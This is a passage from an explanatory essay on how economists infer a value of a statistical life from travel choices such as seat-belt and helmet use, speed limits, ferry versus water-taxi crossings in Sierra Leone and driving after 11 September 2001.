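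Design rules can reduce the danger without making vehicles lighter. Li proposed requiring light trucks to have bumpers at the same height as those on cars, and voluntary changes since 2009 have achieved much of this for SUVs. They have done less for pickups. The share of pickups weighing more than 4,000 pounds rose from 91% in the earlier period to 97% in 2017–22.

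## What seat belts, helmets and speed reveal

Much everyday safety costs time or comfort instead of money. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, a helmet is hot and awkward to carry, and driving slowly makes a journey longer. To infer a VSL from such choices, economists put a money value on the time and the nuisance, then divide by the risk avoided:

VSL = (hours spent × value of an hour + value of the nuisance) / risk avoided

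### What it costs to fasten a seat belt

Suppose a driver makes 1,500 trips a year and spends six seconds on her belt each time. That takes two and a half hours a year, worth $50 if her time is worth $20 an hour. If the belt cuts her risk from 100 micromorts a year to 50, she gives up $1 worth of time for each micromort she avoids, which implies a VSL of $1 million. The table changes one of these illustrative assumptions at a time.

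| Assumptions | Cost per year | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Six seconds a trip, $20 an hour, no discomfort | $50 | $1.0 million |
| Three seconds a trip | $25 | $0.5 million |
| Time worth $40 an hour | $100 | $2.0 million |
| Belt removes only 25 micromorts | $50 | $2.0 million |
| Discomfort worth 5 cents a trip | $125 | $2.5 million |
| Discomfort worth 20 cents a trip | $350 | $7.0 million |

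Discomfort makes the most difference and is the hardest to measure. A researcher can time someone fastening a belt, but the discomfort of wearing it has no market price.

There is more evidence on the value of travel time, but the estimates vary a lot. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, cites two. Small and colleagues studied drivers deciding whether to pay for an uncongested toll lane and valued an hour at 93% of the average wage, though the area was affluent. Wolff studied how fast people drove as petrol prices changed and estimated 54%. American officials valued business travel at the full average wage and personal travel at about 60% of it. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute proposed 150% for business trips and nothing for holiday travel.

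None of these figures was meant for six-second delays. Two and a half free hours are useful to a driver, but the same time split into 1,500 six-second intervals may be worth nothing to her, especially if she buckles up while the engine starts.

### What a yes-or-no choice can show

Even if a researcher knew the cost exactly, one person's decision to wear a seat belt would give only a bound on her VSL. If wearing it costs her $1 for each micromort it removes, she must value avoiding a micromort at $1 or more, so her VSL is at least $1 million, but it could be $20 million. If her neighbour faces the same cost and leaves his belt off, his VSL is at most $1 million, assuming he knows the risk.

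Researchers get closer to a value by comparing many people. If exactly half of the drivers who face a cost of $1 per micromort avoided wear belts, the median VSL is $1 million. If 90% wear them, 90% have a VSL of at least $1 million, but the median could be far higher.

The bound also falls once we count other reasons for wearing a belt. A belt prevents injuries as well as deaths. If preventing injuries accounts for half of the benefit, only $25 of the $50 is a payment for a lower risk of death, and the bound drops to $0.5 million. Fines also lower the bound. If the driver would expect to pay $20 a year in fines without a belt, wearing it costs her a net $30, and the bound falls from the original $1 million to $0.6 million.

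In the United States, belt use rose from 11% in 1980 to about 60% in the mid-1990s. By the end of 1995, every state except New Hampshire required belts. If each driver's choice simply reflected her VSL, the median VSL would have been too low to justify the inconvenience of a belt in 1980 and high enough 15 years later. Laws, publicity and habit are much more likely explanations. Someone who has buckled up since childhood probably doesn't weigh the risk against the inconvenience.

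People who leave their belts off may not be weighing the risk either. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argue that motorists think about one trip at a time, and that the risk on a single trip may be too low to worry them. In the example above, the belt removes a risk of 1 in 30 million on each trip, or about 1 in 400 over 50 years of driving. A driver who ignores the risk on one trip might care a great deal about the risk over 50 years, so her failure to buckle up on one trip is weak evidence of a low VSL. Overconfidence weakens that evidence further, since surveys in several countries in the 1970s found that 75% to 90% of drivers thought they were better than average.

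### Comparing belt use with survey answers

Glenn Blomquist made an early attempt to infer a VSL from seat belt use in *Value of Life Saving* (1979), and in 2004 he reviewed later research on self-protection. As a check, Hakes and Viscusi (2007), in *Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared people's belt use with their own answers to a survey about the value of reducing risk.

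People whose survey answers implied a higher VSL were more likely to wear belts. Belt use also varied as expected with education and with smoking, a sign of someone's general attitude to risk. The VSLs implied by belt use ran from $1.9 million to $8.4 million and were not statistically different from the survey values. Hakes and Viscusi conclude that people consistently balance the safety benefits of belts against the time and discomfort of wearing them.

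The link between survey answers and behaviour is more convincing than the agreement on the amount. It suggests that surveys can identify who is more cautious, even if the amounts they produce are unreliable. The agreement is weaker evidence because the top of the range is more than four times the bottom, so many survey values would fit inside it.

### Helmets and child seats

Blomquist, Miller and Levy (1996), in *Values of Risk Reduction Implied by Motorist Use of Protection Equipment*, extended the method to motorcyclists and children. They inferred the value of reducing children's risk from what parents did.

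A child seat has a price, so part of its cost is easy to observe. Suppose a seat costs $30 for each year of use and takes 30 seconds to fasten on each of 600 trips. At $20 an hour, the time adds $100 a year. If the seat spares the child 13 micromorts a year, a parent who uses it pays $10 per micromort, and so values the child's safety at $10 million or more per expected death prevented. But if the child would otherwise wear an adult belt, only the seat's extra protection counts. If the extra protection were half as large, the minimum would double to $20 million. Where the law requires a child seat, the parent may have bought it mainly to comply.

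Similar arithmetic works for a bicycle helmet. At the British death rate for 2024, someone who cycles 500 miles a year faces about 12 micromorts. If a helmet removes a third of that risk and costs $10 a year, wearing it implies a VSL of at least $2.5 million. If wearing it is also a nuisance worth 5 cents a ride, 200 rides a year double this minimum to $5 million.

Discomfort matters even more for people who refuse protection. At the American death rate, a motorcyclist who rides 2,000 miles a year faces about 610 micromorts. If a helmet removed a third of that risk, it would be worth about $2,900 a year at the official $14.20 per micromort. A rider who goes without one may have a much lower VSL, or may enjoy the wind enough to give up $2,900 worth of safety for it, and we can't tell which from his choice. People who choose to ride motorcycles are also an unusual group, like workers who choose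 dangerous jobs, so their values are a poor guide to those of other travellers.

### What a chosen speed shows

Speed can reveal more than a belt because a driver can adjust it a little at a time. As Jondrow, Bowes and Levy explain in *The Optimal Speed Limit*, a driver's best speed is the one at which the benefit of going slightly faster, a shorter journey, equals the cost to her in fuel and accident risk. At that speed:

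VSL = (value of the time saved by going slightly faster − cost of the extra fuel) / extra risk of death

Going from 65 to 66 miles per hour saves 14 minutes over 1,000 miles, worth about $4.70 at $20 an hour. Suppose it also uses $1.70 more fuel and adds 0.3 micromorts. A driver who is content at 65 is giving up a net $3 to avoid 0.3 micromorts, which implies a VSL of about $10 million. If her time is worth only $10 an hour, the VSL falls by almost four-fifths, to about $2 million, because the fuel cost stays the same.

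If a driver would like to go faster but fears a speeding ticket, the calculation gives only an upper bound. It also covers only her own risk. She ignores much of the danger and pollution that her speed imposes on other people, so the speed that suits her best is higher than the best speed for society. This is the usual argument for speed limits.

### The 65 mph experiment

The best-known study of speed uses choices made by American states. In 1974 Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates, but not on urban interstates or other rural highways. Forty states had raised it by 1988, and seven kept it at 55.

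In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone asked how much travel time was saved for each extra death in the states that adopted the higher limit. They had usable speed data for 21 of those 40 states, and compared them with the seven that kept the 55 mph limit. They also compared rural interstates with roads in the same state whose limit could not change.

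Ashenfelter and Greenstone found almost no correlation between speeds and deaths, probably because people slow down when a road is dangerous, such as in bad weather. To avoid being misled by this, they measured only the changes in speed and deaths that followed the new limit. Speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and death rates rose by about 35%.

These figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

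1. Before the change, people on rural interstates in the adopting states drove for 6.122 billion hours, and 5,187 people died. That is about 1.18 million hours of driving per death.
2. Driving 4% faster cuts travel time by about 3.8%, which saves about 45,000 of those hours.
3. A 35% rise in the death rate adds 0.35 deaths over the same distance.
4. Dividing 45,000 by 0.35 gives about 130,000 hours saved per extra death.

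In the working paper of the same title, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) report a full analysis that gives about 125,000 hours per death. They valued each hour at the average wage of $12.33, which gives $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. That is about $3 million in 2025 prices, little more than a fifth of the official US figure.

The $1.54 million is an upper bound on the VSL of the states that raised their limits, because a state would do so only if it valued the time saved more than the lives lost. If a higher limit saved time worth $1.5 million per death, a state with a VSL of $1 million would raise its limit, but a state with a VSL of $3 million would not. To estimate the VSL itself, the researchers modelled which states adopted the new limit. The estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

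The bound depends directly on the value of time, so valuing an hour at half the wage would cut it to $0.77 million. The calculation also understates the bound because it counts an hour saved by a vehicle as one hour, although the average vehicle carried about 1.7 people. After adjusting for this and for inflation, van Benthem puts the bound at $3.28 million in 2006 dollars.

Estimates for single states are too noisy to use. They range from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used them to show how publication bias could arise. The weighted average for all 21 states was $1.14 million, but the average for the only three states with statistically significant results was $2.31 million. If journals had published only those three results, readers would have seen an average about twice as high as the one for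 all 21 states.

### Legislators made the choice

Legislators, rather than drivers, set the new limits, so the result measures the public's VSL only if legislators knew roughly how many deaths to expect and their choice matched what a typical voter wanted. David Autor, an economist at MIT, sets out both conditions for students in *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life* (2004).

Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both plausible. The National Research Council had published a widely circulated report on speed and deaths in 1984, and no state that raised its limit went back to 55. The second fact is weak support, because legislatures can leave an unpopular or harmful law in place for years. The report also does not show that legislators expected deaths to rise by 35%, since it covered the average effect of speed. If they expected half that increase, they thought they would gain 250,000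 hours per death, and the bound on their VSL would be about $3.1 million instead of $1.54 million.

Effects on other roads could raise the bound too. A higher limit on rural interstates may draw traffic away from more dangerous roads, and may free police to patrol elsewhere. If these changes saved lives, the higher limit caused fewer deaths overall than the comparison suggests.

But the original calculation leaves out every cost except deaths. Van Benthem studied the same policy in California, Oregon and Washington, using detailed records of speeds, crashes, pollution and births. Raising the limit by 10 mph raised speeds by 3–4 mph and fatal accidents by 34–60%. Pollution and fetal deaths also rose near the roads. The table shows the highest VSL, in 2006 dollars, at which the 1987 increases in Oregon and Washington would have been worthwhile, as he adds more costs.

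| Costs counted | Highest VSL that justifies more speed |
|---|---|
| All deaths in crashes | $5.08 million |
| Also non-fatal crashes | $3.70 million |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
| Also infant and fetal health | $1.96 million |
| Also adult health | $0.87 million |
| Only the driver's own costs | $6.02 million |

A driver with a VSL of $4 million would therefore gain by going faster, but society would lose once non-fatal crashes were counted, even before adding the costs of fuel and pollution. The effect on adult health is the least certain part. Valuing time at the official American figures instead of the after-tax wage lowers the driver's own threshold from $6.02 million to $2.36 million.

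States may have raised the speed limit because constituents wanted faster journeys, or because legislators didn't know how much harm it would do. Van Benthem notes that official documents hardly ever mentioned pollution, health or non-fatal accidents, and that much of the science on pollution didn't exist in 1987. Legislators can't have revealed how they valued harms they never considered. The 65 mph study is good evidence of how many hours the higher limit saved per death, but only weak evidence of what the public would pay for safety.

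### Do protected drivers take more risks?

A driver who feels safer may drive faster or pay less attention, which economists call offsetting behaviour. Science Serving Society, a website that publishes the work of the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, separates the reduction in harm that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour from the reduction that actually occurs. The two are related by:

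actual reduction = (1 + f) × expected reduction

Here f measures how drivers respond to wearing a seat belt. If f is 0, they don't change their behaviour. If f is −0.4, a belt that should cut deaths by 50% cuts them by 30%. At −1 the benefit disappears, and below −1 the belt increases deaths.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the response was close to −1. He claimed that American safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers in better-protected cars drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat belt laws found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside them.

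Drivers respond to danger they can see, for example by slowing down on an icy road. But a seat belt doesn't change how a car handles, and most drivers never find out what it does in a crash. They are therefore less likely to respond strongly to belts than to better brakes or tyres, which they notice every day.

Some apparent offsetting comes from differences between drivers who wear belts and those who don't. Suppose belts halve the risk of death and 80% of drivers start wearing them. If all drivers were alike, deaths would fall by 40%. If the 20% who refuse were already twice as likely to die as the rest, deaths would fall by only 33%, even though nobody had changed how they drive.

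When offsetting does occur, it can distort the VSL. Suppose the driver who spends $50 a year on fastening her belt would avoid 50 micromorts at her old speed, but drives faster and avoids only 30. Dividing $50 by 30 micromorts gives a bound of $1.7 million, which is too high because she also got shorter journeys for her $50. If the time she gained was worth about as much to her as the 20 micromorts she gave up, the right bound is still $1 million. Pedestrians bear part of the extra risk from her faster driving but get none of the time savings.

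## Choosing between driving, flying and other ways to travel

A driver who changes her speed trades time for safety. Someone choosing between a ferry and a speedboat usually trades money too, because the two differ in fare, time and risk. If she is indifferent between a safer option and a more dangerous one, her VSL is:

VSL = (extra fare − value of the time saved) / risk avoided

Each term compares the safer option with the more dangerous one. If the safer option is slower, the time saved is negative and adds to its cost. As with seat belts, one person's choice gives only a minimum for her value of a statistical life if she picks the safer option, or a maximum if she picks the more dangerous one.

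### Crossing to Sierra Leone's airport

León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, applied this idea to travel between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and the country's international airport at Lungi. An estuary about 16 km across at its widest separates the two. There is no bridge and the drive around takes over six hours, so travellers cross by ferry, water taxi (a small speedboat), hovercraft or helicopter. The researchers used accidents between 2005 and 2012 to estimate the risks.

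| Option | Fare | Time | Deaths per 100,000 trips | Share of trips in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35–60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 | 2% |

These are large risks. One ferry crossing carries about 44 micromorts, as much as driving 8,400 miles in the United States at the average death rate.

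The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry and saves 55 minutes. For someone who values an hour at $20, the time saved is worth $18.33, so the water taxi's net cost is $19.67. Its risk of death is lower by 1.88 in 100,000. Dividing $19.67 by that reduction gives a VSL of about $1.05 million. Travellers should take the water taxi if their VSL is higher than this and the ferry if it is lower. The table shows how this threshold moves as each assumption changes on its own.

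| Assumption | VSL at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|
| An hour is worth $20 | $1.05 million |
| An hour is worth $10 | $1.53 million |
| An hour is worth $30 | $0.56 million |
| The water taxi takes 35 minutes, as León and Miguel also list | $0.87 million |
| The ferry kills 22 people per 100,000 trips | $0.10 million |

Anyone who values an hour at more than about $41 should take the water taxi even if she puts no value on safety, so researchers can't infer anything about her VSL from her choice.

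León and Miguel interviewed 561 travellers at the landings in August and September 2012. They approached one passenger in four, and nobody refused. The travellers also described earlier crossings, which brought the total to 1,793 trips. The helicopter, hovercraft and water taxi did not all operate throughout the period, so many travellers had chosen from different sets of options at different times. For example, someone who used to take the helicopter revealed her second choice by what she took after the service closed.

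The researchers then estimated how much weight travellers gave to the chance of surviving the trip and to its total cost, including time valued at each person's wage. As in the motorway experiment, the VSL is the ratio of the two weights. The model also included each traveller's ratings of comfort, noise, crowding, the landing place and the other passengers. Without these ratings, a dislike of the helicopter's noise could look like a willingness to pay for safety.

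The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, ranging from $398,000 to $1.14 million for Africans and from $685,000 to $1.26 million for the others. Without the ratings, the estimate for Africans would have been $295,000.

Some of León and Miguel's own checks suggest that their results are less robust than they say. When they dropped trips from before 2010, the average for all travellers rose from $598,000 to $1.23 million. A simpler model that assumed everyone in a group had the same preferences gave $2.96 million for non-Africans, with an interval from −$4.7 million to $10.6 million.

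The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the risks, which were estimated from very few accidents. The water taxi's rate comes from a single accident that killed five people. One more like it would have made the water taxi look more dangerous than the ferry.

The ferry's death rate is doubtful for another reason. León and Miguel count 398 deaths in three ferry accidents, some of them on other routes, and report 4,440 ferry passengers a week. Over the whole period, that works out to about 22 deaths per 100,000 trips, five times the published rate. They may have included passengers on other routes in the published rate to match the deaths. But if the ferry to the airport was much safer or more dangerous than other ferries, the VSL could be very wrong.

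### Did the passengers know which boat was safer?

León and Miguel asked travellers to rank the four options by safety. 63% correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous, but only 7% correctly named the water taxi as the safest, while 60% chose the ferry.

A traveller who thinks the ferry is safer but takes the water taxi is accepting what she sees as extra danger to save time, yet the model counts her as someone who paid for safety. This is a serious problem for the estimates. Among water taxi passengers, 85% gave speed as a reason for their choice and only 43% gave safety, whereas 84% of ferry passengers gave safety.

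Passengers' beliefs about risk can greatly distort a VSL estimate, as the hovercraft shows. In 2012 it cost $40, the same as the water taxi, and was about five minutes faster, but its risk of death was 13 micromorts higher. For someone who values an hour at $20, choosing the hovercraft over the water taxi implies a VSL of at most $125,000. But 80% of hovercraft passengers said they chose it for safety, so they may have put a high value on their lives and been mistaken about which boat was safer.

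To test whether ignorance mattered, León and Miguel compared Sierra Leoneans, who had probably heard more about the accidents, with other Africans. The averages were $412,000 and $857,000, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding each person's first trip changed the overall figure only slightly, to $491,000. They conclude that poor information doesn't explain their results. But these tests would miss a mistake that locals and experienced travellers share, and the belief that the ferry was safest may have been one.

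### Income, fatalism and an elite sample

Higher earners had only a slightly higher VSL. The estimated income elasticity was between 0.03 and 0.04, so doubling someone's wage would raise their VSL by less than 3%. An earlier version, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (2013), reported the same two averages but an elasticity of 1.77, which would more than triple the VSL when income doubles.

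León and Miguel also asked people how much control they had over their lives, on a ten-point scale. The VSL was about 1% lower for each point towards fatalism. Africans were more fatalistic, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.3 for non-Africans. The number of years people expected to live made no significant difference to the VSL.

Together, these factors reduced the gap between Africans and non-Africans by more than a third. But the gap here was only about 5%, whereas the two averages reported earlier differ by 60%. This is probably because the researchers had at most five trips per person, and with so little data the method pulls each person's estimated VSL towards the overall average. That would also make the effect of income look too small. The study is therefore weak evidence about why the two groups differ.

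The travellers in León and Miguel's study were also unusually rich. The Africans in the sample earned an average of $29 an hour, after adjusting for local prices, and 77% had a degree. The Sierra Leoneans earned about 50 times their country's income per head. León and Miguel contrast their results with a study of rural Kenyans, whose willingness to walk further for clean water implied that they valued preventing a child's death from diarrhoea at under $1,000.

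Airport users are the right group whose VSL to use for some decisions, such as whether to build an airport. León and Miguel calculated that a proposed new airport, which people could reach by road, would prevent about 9.5 deaths a year, worth $5.5 million at the African VSL. Discounted at 10%, the benefits total roughly $60 million, about a fifth of the airport's expected cost of $312 million.

### Extra road deaths after 11 September 2001

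Mistaken beliefs can also lead people who want to be safe to choose a more dangerous way to travel. After hijackers crashed four American airliners on 11 September 2001, many people avoided flying. Major airlines carried 18% fewer passengers in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier, according to American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003). Some people drove instead, and several researchers have tried to count the resulting deaths.

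Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) reports that driving rose after the September 11 attacks and stayed higher for about a year. Traffic on rural interstates, which carry much long-distance driving, was about 1% above the previous year's level before September 2001 and 5.2% above it in the last three months of the year.

He then compared the number of fatal crashes with the average for the same months of 1996–2000. He added nine crashes a month to that average because crashes had been slightly more frequent in early 2001. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers he says were killed on the four planes.

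Gigerenzer's first estimate, which covered only the last three months of 2001, was about 350 excess deaths, as the psychologist David Myers notes in *It’s the Mundane Stuff That Kills*. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan estimated 1,018 for the same three months, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).

Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used records of fatal crashes from 1994 to 2003 to compare deaths in private and commercial vehicles, since bad weather or poor roads should affect both. Only deaths in private vehicles rose. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) reported their early estimate of 1,200 extra deaths. Their final estimate was 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total.

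| Estimate | Period | Comparison | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, first estimate | October–December 2001 | Average for the same months, 1996–2000 | About 350 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October–December 2001 | Projection from the trend between 2000 and 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon | Late 2001 | Model with time trends, weather and other controls | 327 a month |
| Gigerenzer, later estimate | October 2001–September 2002 | Average for 1996–2000, plus nine crashes a month | 1,595 |
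| Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon | Whole period affected | Same model | Up to 2,300 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates covering periods of different lengths. The rest comes mostly from how many deaths the researchers expected without the attacks. Sivak and Flannagan's 1,018 extra deaths were 9% of the roughly 11,300 they expected. Gigerenzer's first baseline was only about 670 deaths (6%) higher, but that cut the estimate of extra deaths by two-thirds. Blalock and his colleagues' monthly figure comes to about 980 over three months, close to Sivak and Flannagan's total.

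### How many of those deaths came from avoided flights?

By a rough estimate, swapping flights for the same journeys by road can't plausibly account for 1,000 deaths in three months. The ten airlines in the American Scientist article carried an average of about 138 million passengers per quarter, and a typical flight covered 1,157 km. If the missing 18% of passengers had each driven that distance alone, they would have driven about 29 billion km. At the rural interstate rate of 4.4 driver deaths per billion km, about 130 of them would have died. Even at twice that rate, about 250 would have died.

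Sivak and Flannagan's results support the same conclusion. Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase in deaths. Traffic on rural interstates was about 4% higher than expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. They suggest that people replaced some flights with family car trips to other destinations.

People may also have driven worse. Blalock and his colleagues attributed only about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths they estimated to extra driving. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes how Alexander Rothman and his colleagues studied whether stress after the attacks affected driving and found that deaths rose only in the Northeast, near New York. But deaths also rose in many Midwestern states, and driving increased most where there were more miles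 of highway per person, so stress among people near the attacks can't be the whole explanation.

A reply subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises a related objection to Gigerenzer's first paper. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the roads, but not that the people who died had given up a flight.

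New security checks made flying slower and less pleasant, which may also have kept people off planes. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that the researchers couldn't separate this effect from that of fear. The extra driving stopped after a year while the checks remained, which is some evidence that fear was the cause. But travellers may have got used to the checks.

Fear of one kind of travel doesn't always lead people to a more dangerous one. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that they didn't drive more and that fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and more experience of terrorism.

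### Why flying feels more dangerous than it is

The American Scientist article estimated the risk of a nonstop flight at 0.079 micromorts for 1992–2001, counting the passengers on the planes hijacked on 11 September. Driving more than 18 km on a rural interstate was more dangerous than taking the flight, and driving the length of an average flight was about 65 times as dangerous as flying it. Flying would have been as dangerous as driving if attacks on that scale had happened about once a month for ten years.

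Flying has since become safer. The recent American rate is about 0.01 micromorts per boarding, so a nonstop flight carries the same risk as driving about two miles.

Dread is one reason for the gap between felt and measured risk. People tend to avoid rare events that kill many people at once, which Gigerenzer calls "dread risks", more than hazards that kill as many over a longer time. He notes that medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid hospitals. Humans may have evolved to learn the fear of sudden mass deaths quickly because losing many members at once could have destroyed a small band of hunter-gatherers, but this explanation is hard to test.

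Dread could also be a preference, since someone may know the odds and still think it worse to die in a falling plane than in a car crash. But to justify driving the length of an average flight for that reason, they would have to consider dying in the plane about 65 times as bad.

Control also affects how afraid people feel. A driver can brake or slow down, while an airline passenger can only sit and wait. But Gigerenzer points out that control can't be the whole explanation, because car passengers have little control and usually feel little fear.

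Drivers also tend to overestimate how much safer being in control makes them. Most think they are better than average, as the surveys from the 1970s found, but at most half can be better than the median driver. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average would think driving becomes more dangerous than flying at 36 km, rather than 18 km. That is still shorter than any normal flight, so only extreme overconfidence would make driving look safer.

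Vividness affects how likely people think an event is. Pictures of a plane crash are easy to remember, whereas most fatal car crashes get little attention outside the places where they happen. The extra driving faded within a year, as memories of the attacks became less immediate, which fits this explanation. But dread may have faded at the same time, so the decline doesn't show how much of the original effect came from vividness.

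These feelings can make a calculated VSL negative. Suppose a traveller spends an extra $50 in time and fuel to drive 1,157 km instead of flying, which adds about five micromorts to her risk. Calculated from the true risks, her VSL is −$10 million. But if she believes that the flight carries ten micromorts and the drive only five, she thinks she is paying $10 for each micromort she avoids, so her VSL is at least $10 million. Like the car buyers who feared airbags, she may value her life highly but misjudge which choice is safer.

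### Motorcycles and motorcycle taxis

Motorcyclists face a much higher risk than car drivers but may value their lives nearly as much. *Estimating Cost of Road Traffic Injuries in Iran* cites a study by Le in which people's stated values were $1,874,000 per death avoided in a car and $1,711,000 on a motorcycle, or 9% less.

In many cities, motorcycle taxis save passengers time and money. Suppose a ride carries a risk of one micromort and the same journey by car carries 0.1. The motorcycle costs $3 less and saves 20 minutes, worth $0.67 to a passenger who values her time at $2 an hour. If she takes it, she gains $3.67 in exchange for an extra 0.9 micromorts, so her VSL is at most about $4.1 million. That limit is so high for someone with a low income that she could take a ride that looks reckless to a visitor and still put a high value on safety relative to her income.

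Surveys of motorcycle taxi riders can give surprisingly high values. In *Cost of Commercial Motorcycle Accidents in Uganda*, riders said they would pay an average of $89 a year for a lower risk of death, which implied a VSL of $1.78 million. That is about three times the figure for the much richer Africans crossing to Lungi. These numbers imply a risk reduction of only 5 in 100,000, and surveys tend to produce high VSLs for reductions that small.

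Killeen's experiment in Nairobi addresses mistaken beliefs directly. The participants are motorcycle taxi passengers, few of whom wear helmets. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, passengers receive randomly varied information about the dangers of the taxis and how well helmets work, then play a game that measures how much a helmet is worth to them. gui2de's *Valuing Health and Safety in Kenya*, the project page of a Georgetown University research group, reports a sample of 1,536 consumers.

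In games of this kind, each passenger states the least cash she would take instead of a free helmet. The researcher then draws an amount at random. If it is above her figure, she gets that amount in cash, and otherwise she gets the helmet. She has no reason to exaggerate, because her answer affects only which of the two she gets, not how much cash is on offer. Poor passengers also don't have to find money for the helmet.

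If the more encouraging information makes passengers think a helmet removes 200 more micromorts over its life, and they demand $10 more to give it up, they value each micromort at five cents, which implies a VSL of $50,000. Discomfort doesn't distort the result, because helmets are just as hot and awkward for passengers given the other information. The same design would have helped at Lungi, where the researchers observed people's choices without being able to change their beliefs.

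The game measures the value of wearing a helmet, not of choosing a safer vehicle. According to *Estimating willingness to pay for motorcycle helmet and its determinants*, a helmet may cut the risk of death by up to 39%, so a passenger who wears one still accepts most of that risk.

### Paying to avoid a type of aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A passenger who pays more to avoid a model after such crashes could be paying for safety, but whether the extra cost makes sense depends on how risky she thinks the model is.

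Suppose avoiding an aircraft model costs $50. At the official $14.20 per micromort, that is worthwhile only if a flight on that model carries about 3.5 more micromorts than the alternative. The average U.S. boarding carries 0.01, so the model would have to be roughly 350 times as dangerous as average. If it were only ten times as dangerous, avoiding it would be worth about $1.30.

A new model with a bad record might pass that test for a while. If it crashed twice in its first 500,000 flights and killed everyone on board, the estimated risk would be four micromorts per flight, and avoiding it would be worth about $57. But two crashes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 micromorts, which makes avoiding the model worth between $7 and $200. Once engineers have fixed the fault, the risk no longer justifies paying to avoid the model, even if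 passengers are still afraid.

Fares alone can't show which of these beliefs passengers hold, because two flights on the same route may differ in departure time, legroom and airline as well as aircraft. Comparing bookings on otherwise similar flights before and after a crash could show that people avoid the aircraft model that crashed, but calculating a VSL from the result would also require measuring how dangerous they think that model is.

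### Can a self-driving taxi's fare show what people pay for safety?

Suppose a five-mile ride in a self-driving taxi costs $5 more than the same ride with a human driver. At the average American rate for cars, the ordinary ride carries about 0.027 micromorts. Even if the self-driving taxi removed all of that risk, the improvement would be worth only 38 cents at the official VSL. A passenger who paid the extra $5 solely to lower their risk of death would need a VSL of almost $190 million.

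Even if fewer injuries were worth three times as much to her as the lower risk of death, the total benefit would be only about $1.50. Unless she greatly overestimates the danger of ordinary taxis, she must be paying most of the premium for something else, such as privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty. Other passengers might distrust the technology or want a driver to help with their bags, so a self-driving taxi that had to charge less than its rivals wouldn't show that passengers put a negative value on safety.

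Crash records can show whether the taxis are safer, but deaths are too rare to show this quickly. The average is 5.3 deaths per billion passenger miles, so a fleet would need about 570 million passenger miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Injury crashes are more common, so researchers can compare those sooner, although a fall in injuries doesn't guarantee an equal fall in deaths. The comparison should use human drivers on the same streets, because a taxi that stays in a city centre avoids the fast rural roads where the risk of death is higher.

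Researchers could find out what passengers would pay for safety alone by offering them rides that differ only in fare and crash record. The difference in risk on one ride would be a few hundredths of a micromort, far smaller than the risks that already confuse people in surveys. Asking about a year of rides would make the numbers easier to grasp. Someone who takes 400 five-mile rides a year faces about 11 micromorts, and halving that risk would be worth about $75 a year at the official VSL, or 19 cents a ride.

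## Calculating a price for one's own risk

A traveller can use micromorts to work out what a safety feature is worth to her. The calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate her yearly risk of death from the miles she travels and the conditions she travels in.
2. Estimate how many micromorts a year the feature would remove.
3. Multiply by the amount she would pay to avoid one micromort.
4. Discount the result over the years she will use the feature.
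5. Add the value of preventing injuries and of protecting other occupants.
6. Compare the total with the full cost, including any extra fuel or repairs.

Suppose an option on a new car lowers the driver's risk of death by 10 micromorts a year for ten years. At the official US value of $14.20 per micromort, each year's reduction is worth $142. At a 3% discount rate, all ten years together are worth 8.53 times as much, or about $1,210. The table repeats the calculation at half and double the official value.

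| Value per micromort | Driver alone | With a passenger on half of all trips |
|---|---|---|
| $7.10 | $610 | $910 |
| $14.20 | $1,210 | $1,820 |
| $28.40 | $2,420 | $3,630 |

A driver who travels alone should buy the option at $400 and refuse it at $4,000, whichever of these values she uses. She needs to think harder about her own value only if the price falls in between.

### Estimating the risk and the reduction

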